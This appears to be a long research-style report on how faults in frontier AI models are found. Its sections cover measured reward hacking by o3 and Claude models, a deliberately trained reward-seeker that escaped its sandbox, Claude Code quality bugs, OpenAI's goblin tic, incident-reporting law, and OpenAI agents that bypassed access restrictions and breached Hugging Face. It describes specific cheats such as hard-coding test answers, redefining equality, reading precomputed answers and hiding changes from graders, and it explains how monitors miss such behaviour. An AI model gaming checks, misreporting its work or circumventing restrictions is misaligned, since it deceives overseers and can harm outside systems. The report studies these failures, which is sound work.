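METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* followed on June 5 with more detail. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, in about 30% of runs, and on one task it cheated in every run. METR suggests that RE-Bench made cheating easier because the model could read the whole scoring program, which may also have prompted it to cheat. The gap could also have other causes, since the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and METR used different software around the model.

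These rates come from an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version. In one case, the released model had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program searched memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing. In another case, the model redefined "equals" so that every comparison with the right answer came out true.

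The main findings of early 2025 came from different people at different stages:

| Finding | Who made it | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cases tests | Anthropic | Before |
| Early o3 cheats in about 1% of attempts | METR | Before, published on April 16 |
| Released o3 cheats in similar ways | METR | After, published 50 days later |

METR also published an evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on April 4, about six weeks after the model's release. In June it mentioned that it had noticed similar cheating by that model and by OpenAI's older o1.

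METR may have missed some cases. On RE-Bench it looked for suspiciously high scores, and on HCAST it had another model read the records and flag possible cheating. People then checked the flagged runs. When METR used both methods on the same runs by an older Claude model, two cases were found by both methods, two more by the monitoring model alone, and one more by the search for high scores alone.

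The overlap between the two methods can be used to estimate how many cases both missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. The monitoring model caught two of the three cases that the high scores revealed. If it caught two-thirds of all cases, its four finds imply a total of six. The two methods together found five, so both missed one. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are tiny, and it could easily be too low, since both methods might miss a subtle cheat that failed to raise the score.

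METR also checked whether o3's reasoning, which OpenAI normally keeps private, would reveal the cheating. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on the reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries and sent back the 15 most suspicious examples and ten random others. METR's staff confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about cheating and closely matched what o3 had described in its visible output. This arrangement let METR check for misbehavior without access to all of the reasoning.

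### Telling the model not to cheat

METR tested whether o3 had misunderstood its tasks, in which case clearer instructions should have helped. It gave o3 a task to write a faster version of a program that trains a language model. The new program has to produce almost the same weights as the original, so a model can cheat by copying the original's finished weights instead of training.

METR tried four additions to the prompt, with 20 runs each, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists do research with real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

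The model seems to have recognized, at least in some cases, that its cheating went against the user's intention. After o3 planned one of its cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, though, it consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR's human test-takers could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in a similar way.

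A software engineer later repeated the experiment as a one-week course project, running each version of the prompt ten times and using another model to judge the results. With the original instructions, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Adding a sentence that forbade copying the reference model had no effect, and neither did a much longer and clearer prompt. But when the engineer warned that any cheating would get it disqualified, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. The engineer then rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague who was leaving for lunch, and o3 went back to cheating.

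One explanation is that o3 was pursuing a high score and cheated less when cheating seemed likely to prevent it from getting one. Its messages sometimes described the task as a contest with an automatic grader. But a model can also respond to small changes in wording for unknown reasons, and ten runs of one sentence can't show which explanation is right. The replication makes METR's main result more convincing, because someone with no stake in it found the same cheating in a slightly different version of the task.

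### Claude 4: less cheating after three months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before the release, staff made several changes to reduce reward hacking. They fixed training tasks that were easy to exploit, made the reward signal harder to game, and rewrote instructions that conflicted with what the tests rewarded. They improved the classifiers that detected cheating and trained human reviewers to spot it. They also built new tests for reward hacking and ran them throughout training to catch any increase early.

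Some of these tests used hard but solvable problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to cheat. Others were impossible, for example because of a bug in a test or missing software, so an honest model would have to report the problem instead of claiming success. The last two rows of the table come from the tasks Anthropic used to train the models.

| Rate of reward hacking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
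|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks, classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Hard tasks, hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to hard-code | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Anthropic reports average reductions in reward hacking of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. On the hard tasks, cheating fell by about 80% to 90% as measured by the classifier, but only by about half as measured by the hidden tests. Some of the failures on hidden tests may have been honest mistakes, which better training against cheating would not remove. On impossible tasks, both new models still cheated about half the time unless the prompt told them not to.

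Anthropic also corrected its own figures for how often models cheated on impossible tasks when told not to. It raised Opus 4's figure from 5% to 19% after finding an error, and lowered Sonnet 4's from 10% to 7%. The card still lists the instruction as reducing cheating more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4, but the corrected figures give factors of about 2.7 and 7.3.

One of the impossible tasks asked for a function that calculates integrals, the areas under curves. Anthropic had planted an error in the fourth test, which expected 0.152621 when the correct answer was about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution, couldn't work out why the test kept failing, and hard-coded the answers to all four tests. Even when the prompt included an instruction not to hard-code, it added a special case for the faulty test.

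Without that instruction, Opus 4 also added a special case, but it told the user that the expected value appeared to be wrong. With the instruction, it left its correct solution alone and reported the error. This is a big improvement for programmers, because a failing test with an explanation is much easier to deal with than a false success.

### Other companies' models and the effect of reasoning training

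Anthropic's figures compare its own models on its own tests. *EvilGenie* (November 2025), a public benchmark, found explicit reward hacking by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misbehavior by a third, Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers used hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model judge to detect cheating. The judge worked very well in clear-cut cases, and hidden tests added little. Developers can therefore catch obvious cheating easily, though ambiguous cases remain difficult.

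*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) presented a wider set of eight tests, five of them unrelated to coding. The paper's term "specification gaming" includes reward hacking after release. In one test, a customer service bot could improve its ratings by sending the feedback link mainly to friendly customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. A third gave the model several instruction files, one of them empty, and checked whether it would invent an answer for the missing task.

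Every leading model tested gamed most of the eight tests at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low rate is surprising given how often it had cheated on Anthropic's impossible tasks, but most of the new tests involved no code, and the coding tests normally allowed the model to give up. A model's rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the task.

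The researchers also examined whether reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks causes models to cheat, by comparing four open-weight models before and after this training. The cheating rate rose in all four, by between 32% and 170% of its original level. On coding tests it rose by an average of 301%, to about four times the original rate, and on the other tests by an average of 43%.

This is good evidence that reasoning training increases cheating, since each pair shares the same starting model. But some earlier versions may have cheated less only because they couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. The training data was also secret for most models, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned specific cheats or better reasoning generally helped them notice opportunities. In the pair with the smallest increase, the earlier model had already learned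 from examples written by models with reasoning training.

More reasoning during the task had a weaker effect. All six models tested at different reasoning settings cheated more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference could have been chance. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other setting.

Instructions worked better here than they had for METR. Forbidding the exact cheat reduced the cheating rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. It almost eliminated cheating in the sales test but helped less with coding. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't do, Grok invented an answer for the empty file 7% of the time, and every other model did so less than 3% of the time. But a company can only forbid cheats it has thought of, so such precise instructions would probably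 help less in ordinary use.

### Lower rates in 2026, but no cure

METR detected o3's cheating during a 15-day evaluation, while Anthropic has spent more than a year reducing the same kind of fault. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on impossible coding problems 45.0% of the time and Mythos Preview 37.5%. The 2025 figures were 78% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% for the Claude 4 models, which suggests that the rate halved over 14 months.

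When the prompt included an instruction not to cheat, however, the figures were 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20.0% for Mythos Preview, compared with 7% for Sonnet 4 a year earlier. The summary describes Mythos Preview's rates as lower than those of all previous models, so Anthropic probably used different problems in 2026. If so, the overall fall from 78% to 37.5% is also uncertain. The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is more reliable because Anthropic used the same test for both.

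The same summary reports how often models cheated on impossible tasks that they tried to do by clicking through programs on a screen. Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time normally and 31.6% when told not to, so the instruction didn't help. Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time normally and 3.8% when told not to.

By autumn, Anthropic was also measuring whether its models tell users when they take shortcuts. Anthropic (2026) describes programming tasks where the model could find an existing answer, for example in a newer version of the same software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less likely than Sonnet 5, and slightly less likely than the larger Opus 5.5, to use such an answer without telling the user.

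Anthropic gave models records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from the automatic grader, and asked them to summarise the work. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. In the other 3.8% of cases, a user relying on the summary would not have learned of them. Because the cheating had already occurred in these sessions, the test measures how honestly a model reports cheating, not how often it cheats.

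People disagree about how far this progress can go. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay urging more researchers to study the problem, argues that they should get better feedback than in many other areas of AI safety because reward hacking is already common. The improvement in Claude 4 supports this, since Anthropic could watch the rate fall as it changed the training. But the essay also predicts that reward hacking will increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, unless researchers find more robust solutions.

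In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) write that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking, and that the problem will probably get harder as models get smarter. To see what might happen without strong precautions, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments where they knew a model could cheat.

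In simulated security tests, the resulting model escaped from its restricted environment, stole credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version before this training never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model behaved well in tests without a clear grader, so ordinary checks would have revealed very little. Because the experiment deliberately used flawed environments, it shows what severe reward hacking can cause but not how often released models behave this way.

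Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its real models in 2026, after misbehavior during cybersecurity tests led it to re-examine them. It admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking challenge that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules.

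## From the first complaint to the cause

Cheating usually leaves evidence in the code, so a careful tester can see what the model did. The developer learns of many other faults only from complaints that the model seems worse than it was last week, and the same symptom can have several causes. If a coding agent keeps forgetting its plan, the model may be poorly trained, its reasoning setting may be too low, a bug in the harness may be deleting its notes, or the user may have given it a harder job. Retraining the model would not fix a bug in the harness, so the developer has to find the cause before fixing it.

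### How complaints travel and where they get lost

The simplest report is a click on a thumbs-down button. Clicks are plentiful and easy to count, but staff can't tell from a click whether the answer was false, rude or just too long. Claude Code users can also type a feedback command and describe the problem. The most useful descriptions list the exact steps that produce the problem, because an engineer can repeat those steps with and without a suspected change.

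Many people complain in public. By late August 2025, users were posting on Reddit, X and YouTube that Claude's answers had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic later admitted it had taken too long to notice the problem on its own.

Outside researchers can add measurements. Stella Laurenzo published an audit of Claude Code on GitHub that covered the agent's actions and 17,871 blocks of its reasoning. She found that the reasoning had become shallower, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). This was a good clue, because two of the three causes that Anthropic eventually found had reduced or deleted the agent's reasoning. But few customers keep thousands of session files and know how to analyse them.

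Some faults never prompt a report. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that a person working with an agent notices a drop in quality and corrects it, whereas in an automated pipeline the damage may not appear until three tasks later. Some reports reach the wrong people, like the complaint about Sydney that puzzled a Microsoft representative.

Privacy rules can also make a complaint harder to investigate. Anthropic limits engineers' access to customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), this protected users but kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to examine. If someone complained on Reddit but didn't submit the conversation, engineers had no example to test.

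Many of the reports that do arrive get lost among the usual complaints. A service with 100,000 daily sessions might normally receive 1,800 to 2,200 complaints a day. If a new bug spoils 0.8% of sessions and a quarter of the affected users complain, that adds 200 complaints, which could pass for ordinary variation. If the bug spreads to 16% of sessions, it adds 4,000, roughly tripling the total. The 0.8% and 16% figures come from a real bug in August 2025, which Anthropic traced only after it had spread.

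### What companies must report to governments

California's SB 53 sets short deadlines for reporting faults, but few faults qualify. The law gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

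An incident counts as critical if someone dies or is injured because model weights were stolen or altered, or because the developer lost control of a model. It also counts if harm results from a "catastrophic risk", roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Deception by a model can qualify without injury, but only if the model used it to evade its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke this, and doing so materially increased catastrophic risk.

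These conditions excluded a serious case in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

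SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical incidents, but the state has to review only the developers' reports. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it need not include the cause. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from January 2027 the legislature and governor will receive an anonymised summary each year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, where the same lack of information could arise.

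The European Union's rules cover more kinds of harm. Developers can comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or by other suitable means, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's deadlines, which appear in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

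| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In the first report, the company describes what happened, who was harmed and what it is doing in response, but it can leave the root cause for later. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It then has 60 days to file a final report that includes the cause. Because the 60 days begin only once the incident is resolved, the code sets no fixed deadline for finding the cause.

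The code also requires the start and end dates of each incident, or the best available estimates. Databases built from news articles usually lack these dates, but the companies send them to regulators, not to the public. Companies that sign the code must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

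Neither set of rules is meant for a verbal tic or a forgetful coding agent. OpenAI and Anthropic traced those faults from ordinary complaints.

### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI first clearly saw that its models mentioned goblins unusually often in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not consider this especially alarming at the time. A rare word can become much more common and still be rare, and a single mention of a goblin in an answer could be charming.

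In March 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out, staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found that the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

For example, if 100,000 responses contained 300 goblins, the Nerdy personality would have written 2,500 of the responses and 200 of the goblins, or eight goblins per 100 responses. All the other responses together would have 100 goblins in 97,500 responses, or about 0.1 per 100. The Nerdy rate was therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

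(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Mentions of goblins were spread less evenly than would be expected if the models had just picked up a trend from the internet. The Nerdy system prompt explained some of them, since it told the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. But they also seemed to become more common with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was encouraging them.

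Staff used Codex to compare answers that models had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" in them and some without. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task was important because answers to a question about a fantasy game will tend to mention goblins regardless of the reward signal.

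This didn't explain the remaining third of the mentions, which came from responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But when staff tracked the words through training, they found that mentions with and without the prompt had grown by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions of goblins doubled from four to eight per 100 answers with the prompt, they might also double from 0.05 to 0.1 without it. The same network produces both kinds of answers, so strengthening a habit in one setting can strengthen it in another.

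OpenAI then spread the habit further by reusing its models' answers as training examples. The reward had made goblins more common in those answers, and a model trained on them mentioned goblins even more often. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

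### Why GPT-5.5 had the habit too

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it learned the same habit. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

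Staff already knew what to look for, so they noticed the fault as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. They added an instruction against it to the prompt. Removing the fault from the model's weights would have required more training.

OpenAI has not said exactly when it found the cause. It published its account on April 29, so the search ended roughly four to six months after the first clear sighting, too late for the next model. OpenAI seems to have given the goblins low priority for much of that time. The later investigation took two months at most. OpenAI might have kept the problem out of GPT-5.5 by looking harder in November, although the pattern was fainter then and may have been more difficult to trace.

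Ignoring the goblins was reasonable, since they did little harm. But a harmful habit could spread through reused answers in the same way and also look minor at first. It might be harder to trace, too, because a simple text search can't count every habit the way it can count goblins. Users had originally complained about overfamiliar answers, for example, and a person or a model has to read an answer to judge whether it is overfamiliar.

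### Three faults that looked like one

The Claude Code troubles of spring 2026 had three causes, which overlapped in a confusing way:

| Change | In effect | Days | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | People who kept the default setting |
| Bug that deleted old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | People who resumed a session after an hour |
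| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | Users of three Claude models |

Customers could give contradictory but accurate accounts because the three changes affected different users at different times. Someone who always chose high reasoning effort would have had no trouble until the bug of March 26, while someone who kept the default and never left a session idle would have had trouble from March 4 but would not have been affected by the bug. For almost a week in April, none of the three changes was in effect. Together, the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

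Anthropic already knew the cause of the reduced reasoning, because it had made the change deliberately and told users about it in the program. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. When people complained, Anthropic added a startup notice and an on-screen selector to make the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. It restored the higher setting only after more complaints. Anthropic therefore seems to have spent most of the 34 days deciding whether the complaints justified a reversal.

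The bug that deleted old reasoning was much harder to explain. After a user resumed an idle session, Claude Code made the server discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent could lose even the reasoning behind its current work. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

Anthropic believes this bug also made some people reach their usage limits sooner than expected. Claude Code normally saves money by storing text that the model has already processed. The bug changed the text at every turn, so the model couldn't reuse what was stored and had to process the text again. Someone sorting complaints by topic could easily have treated the agent's forgetfulness and the early usage limits as separate problems.

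### Why Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problem

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and staff who used the program in their own work. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so an engineer could test the public version, follow a customer's steps and still see nothing wrong. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

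Anthropic described a session left idle for an hour as a corner case, but some customers routinely returned to such sessions. Willison had 11 of them open when he wrote about the bug, and he estimated that he spent more time in them than in recently started ones. Tests that always start a new session would never trigger the bug, though he could encounter it throughout the day.

The word limits were hard to catch because their effect was small. Anthropic had tested them for several weeks without seeing any decline. The 3% drop appeared only when staff ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time. They were already investigating the earlier complaints, which may be why the limits lasted only four days.

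A drop of three percentage points in an agent's success rate can easily be mistaken for random variation. If engineers test an agent that solves 60% of its tasks on two random samples of 500 tasks, the scores will typically differ by about that much even when nothing has changed, since √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) is about 0.031. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 57%, they would need about 4,200 tasks for each version. They would need fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks, but a quick check would still tend to miss the change.

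Some users doubted that Anthropic had found everything. According to InfoQ, one Reddit user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. Others complained that Claude Code was handing work to a cheaper model, Haiku, more often than they expected, which Anthropic did not address in its account. Anthropic may well be right about its three causes, but they may not explain every complaint. Outsiders can't easily check, because they can't rerun the whole service as it was in March.

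### The bugs of summer 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar puzzle the previous summer, when three bugs in the systems that run Claude overlapped. On August 5, 2025, one bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer conversations, at first affecting 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to traffic distribution on August 29 made the problem worse, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, 30 days after the bug began, and took up to two more weeks to deploy the fix everywhere.

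The company's public notice, quoted in Willison (2025), *Anthropic status*, said the problem affected a small percentage of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Both statements can be true, because at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. The requests weren't actually independent. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one customer could get a series of bad answers while a colleague got none.

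On August 25, Anthropic introduced another bug, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into code. Staff identified it and reversed the change on September 2, eight days later. The strange symptoms probably made the bug easier to find, since a Thai word in an English paragraph is clearly a malfunction, while a slightly worse answer could be bad luck.

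The strangest bug affected how Claude chose its next word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every option, and the software then picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find those options, but a flaw in the method sometimes made it discard the most likely one.

A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden this flaw for about eight months. In August 2025, they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper flaw. The bug was also unusually hard to study because its behavior could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the software change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it couldn't reproduce the fault there.

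Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The company had found the root causes of the reported problems by September 12, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). That was two weeks after complaints jumped and 38 days after the first bug began.

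Afterwards, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing of the systems that serve customers, and better debugging tools. These measures may have helped in 2026, when it could immediately rule out the systems that run the model as the cause. But the new faults were in Claude Code's settings, memory and prompt, and Anthropic's tests still missed them at first.

### Finding the cause when several things have changed

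When a complaint follows ten recent changes, engineers can remove them one at a time, which takes ten tests. But changes can also interact. Anthropic found that its word limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible on-off combinations. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, especially when each test needs thousands of tasks to detect a small effect.

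Gradual releases can make it much easier to find the cause. If a company gives a change to a random 5% of users and they complain twice as often as everybody else, staff have a strong reason to suspect the change. Ordinary swings in complaints affect both groups, so they don't distort the comparison. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that might make the agent less capable. It also said that more staff would use the exact public version, and that it would run broad tests on each model whenever it changed Claude Code's system prompt.

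If a company first releases a new version to only 5% of users, a rare fault will take about 20 times as long to appear as it would if everyone had that version. Fewer people encounter the fault each day, but the company may see no problems during the trial and wrongly conclude that the change is safe.

AI may shorten the search. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic gave it the code change that had caused the forgetfulness, along with the other code it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not. This was easier than the original review in one respect, because Anthropic already knew which change contained a serious bug. In everyday use, an AI reviewer has to find such a bug among many harmless changes, without raising so many false alarms that engineers stop reading its warnings.

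## Does discovery slow down as tasks get longer and harder to check?

Most of the faults described so far showed up in a single answer or a few hours of coding. AI agents can now work alone for days, and checking what one did may mean reading thousands of steps, so faults could take longer to find. But developers can have other models read every step, and in September 2026 OpenAI's monitors detected a serious breach within 15 minutes.

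### Fewer finished tasks and longer reviews

Suppose an agent has a fault in 1% of its tasks, roughly the rate at which METR caught o3 cheating. People can see the fault only by reviewing the finished work, and the company reviews 1% of tasks. If the agent finishes 10,000 short tasks a day, reviewers check 100 of them and find one faulty task on average, so the mean wait for the first discovery is one day.

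Now suppose customers start 100 tasks a day and each takes a week. No task finishes in the first week, and after that reviewers check one a day. Only one review in 100 finds the fault, so the mean wait is 100 days plus the week. About one time in 20, the reviewers need more than 300 days. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, though it later cancelled the release. On a schedule like that, a fault like this could easily stay hidden until the next model arrived.

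Both results come from the same formula:

mean wait = L + 1 ÷ (N × r × p × c)

Here L is the length of a task in days (close to zero for the short tasks), N is the number of tasks finished each day, r is the share of tasks that people review, p is the share with the fault, and c is the chance that a reviewer recognises the fault. The examples assume that reviewers always recognise it (c = 1). If the long tasks are so specialised that reviewers recognise the fault only half the time, the mean wait rises from 107 days to 207.

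The company could hire more reviewers, but long tasks also take longer to check. If a short task takes five minutes to review and a week-long task takes a working day, one person can review about 100 short tasks or one long task in a day. The company would need about 100 reviewers, enough to read every task, to bring the mean wait for the long tasks down to eight days.

A reviewer who samples individual steps may also miss harm that comes from the whole sequence. For example, a company might ask an agent to cut its storage costs over a week. On Monday the agent shortens the time the company keeps old backups. On Wednesday it switches off a copying job that seems to duplicate the backups, and on Friday it deletes files that nobody has opened for a year. A manager might approve each step, but together they leave the company with no copy of some old tax records.

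Fewer people can judge expert work, too. Almost anyone can see that a chatbot shouldn't praise Hitler, but few can check a new result in mathematics. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for how fluids move. Even if experts can check the final argument, nobody can read everything the agents did to reach it.

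On the other hand, a longer task gives a fault more chances to appear. In the example above, 1% of tasks are faulty whatever their length. If instead every ten minutes of work had a 1% chance of a fault, a week-long task would contain about ten faults, and nearly every task would have at least one. The first review would probably find one, about eight days after release. OpenAI found something similar when it investigated a July 2026 incident: models could become more likely to misbehave when a task was harder or when they had reasoned about it for longer.

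Some long tasks have results that are easy to check. If an agent spends a week writing a proof in a formal language, a program can verify the proof regardless of how the agent found it. But this check covers only the result, and an agent can produce a correct result while doing something its user forbade.

### OpenAI's long-running model

This happened at OpenAI in 2026 with a model that staff had been using internally for very long tasks. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.

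In one test, staff asked the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The contest's instructions asked entrants to post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access, then posted its entry on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them.

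The entry contained a real improvement, so someone who reviewed only the result would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to get private solutions that other AI systems had submitted to the same problem. OpenAI concluded that steps can each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved, much like the deleted tax records.

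OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models got worse at this during long tasks. A new monitor checked the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately, and could pause a session and alert the user.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company rated all the missed ones as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. A replay also doesn't always reproduce the original misbehavior, because the model's choices vary and the copy of the environment is imperfect.

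OpenAI then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks of use. The case is mixed evidence on whether longer tasks slow discovery, because tests designed for shorter tasks missed the faults, but staff found them while only a few people were using the model. OpenAI gave no dates for the first incident or the pause, so we can't tell how long discovery took.

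### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on July 20, the same day it realised that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The models had been taking an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI (2026) said the next day that it had left the safeguards for long-running models off because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them.

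This was a test and not a release, but the dates show how long a developer can take to recognise what its own agents are doing:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
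| July 9 | The models are active in outside systems |
| July 11 to 13 | The models are active in Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises a further alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the breach with its own models |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

OpenAI recognised the problem 11 days after July 9, 23 days after the June 27 alert, and almost eight weeks after the team's observation in May. Hugging Face noticed the breach first. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.

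The length of the records can't explain all of this delay, because people at OpenAI had seen some of the evidence. After the June alert, responders traced the suspicious activity to agents in the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the earlier activity meant.

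OpenAI has since accepted that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says the monitoring system it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The warning would then have come about ten days earlier, assuming staff had taken it more seriously than the one in June.

Other companies may have found similar incidents by reviewing earlier tests. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. If the companies searched for these incidents only because of OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents could otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

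### Monitors that read every step

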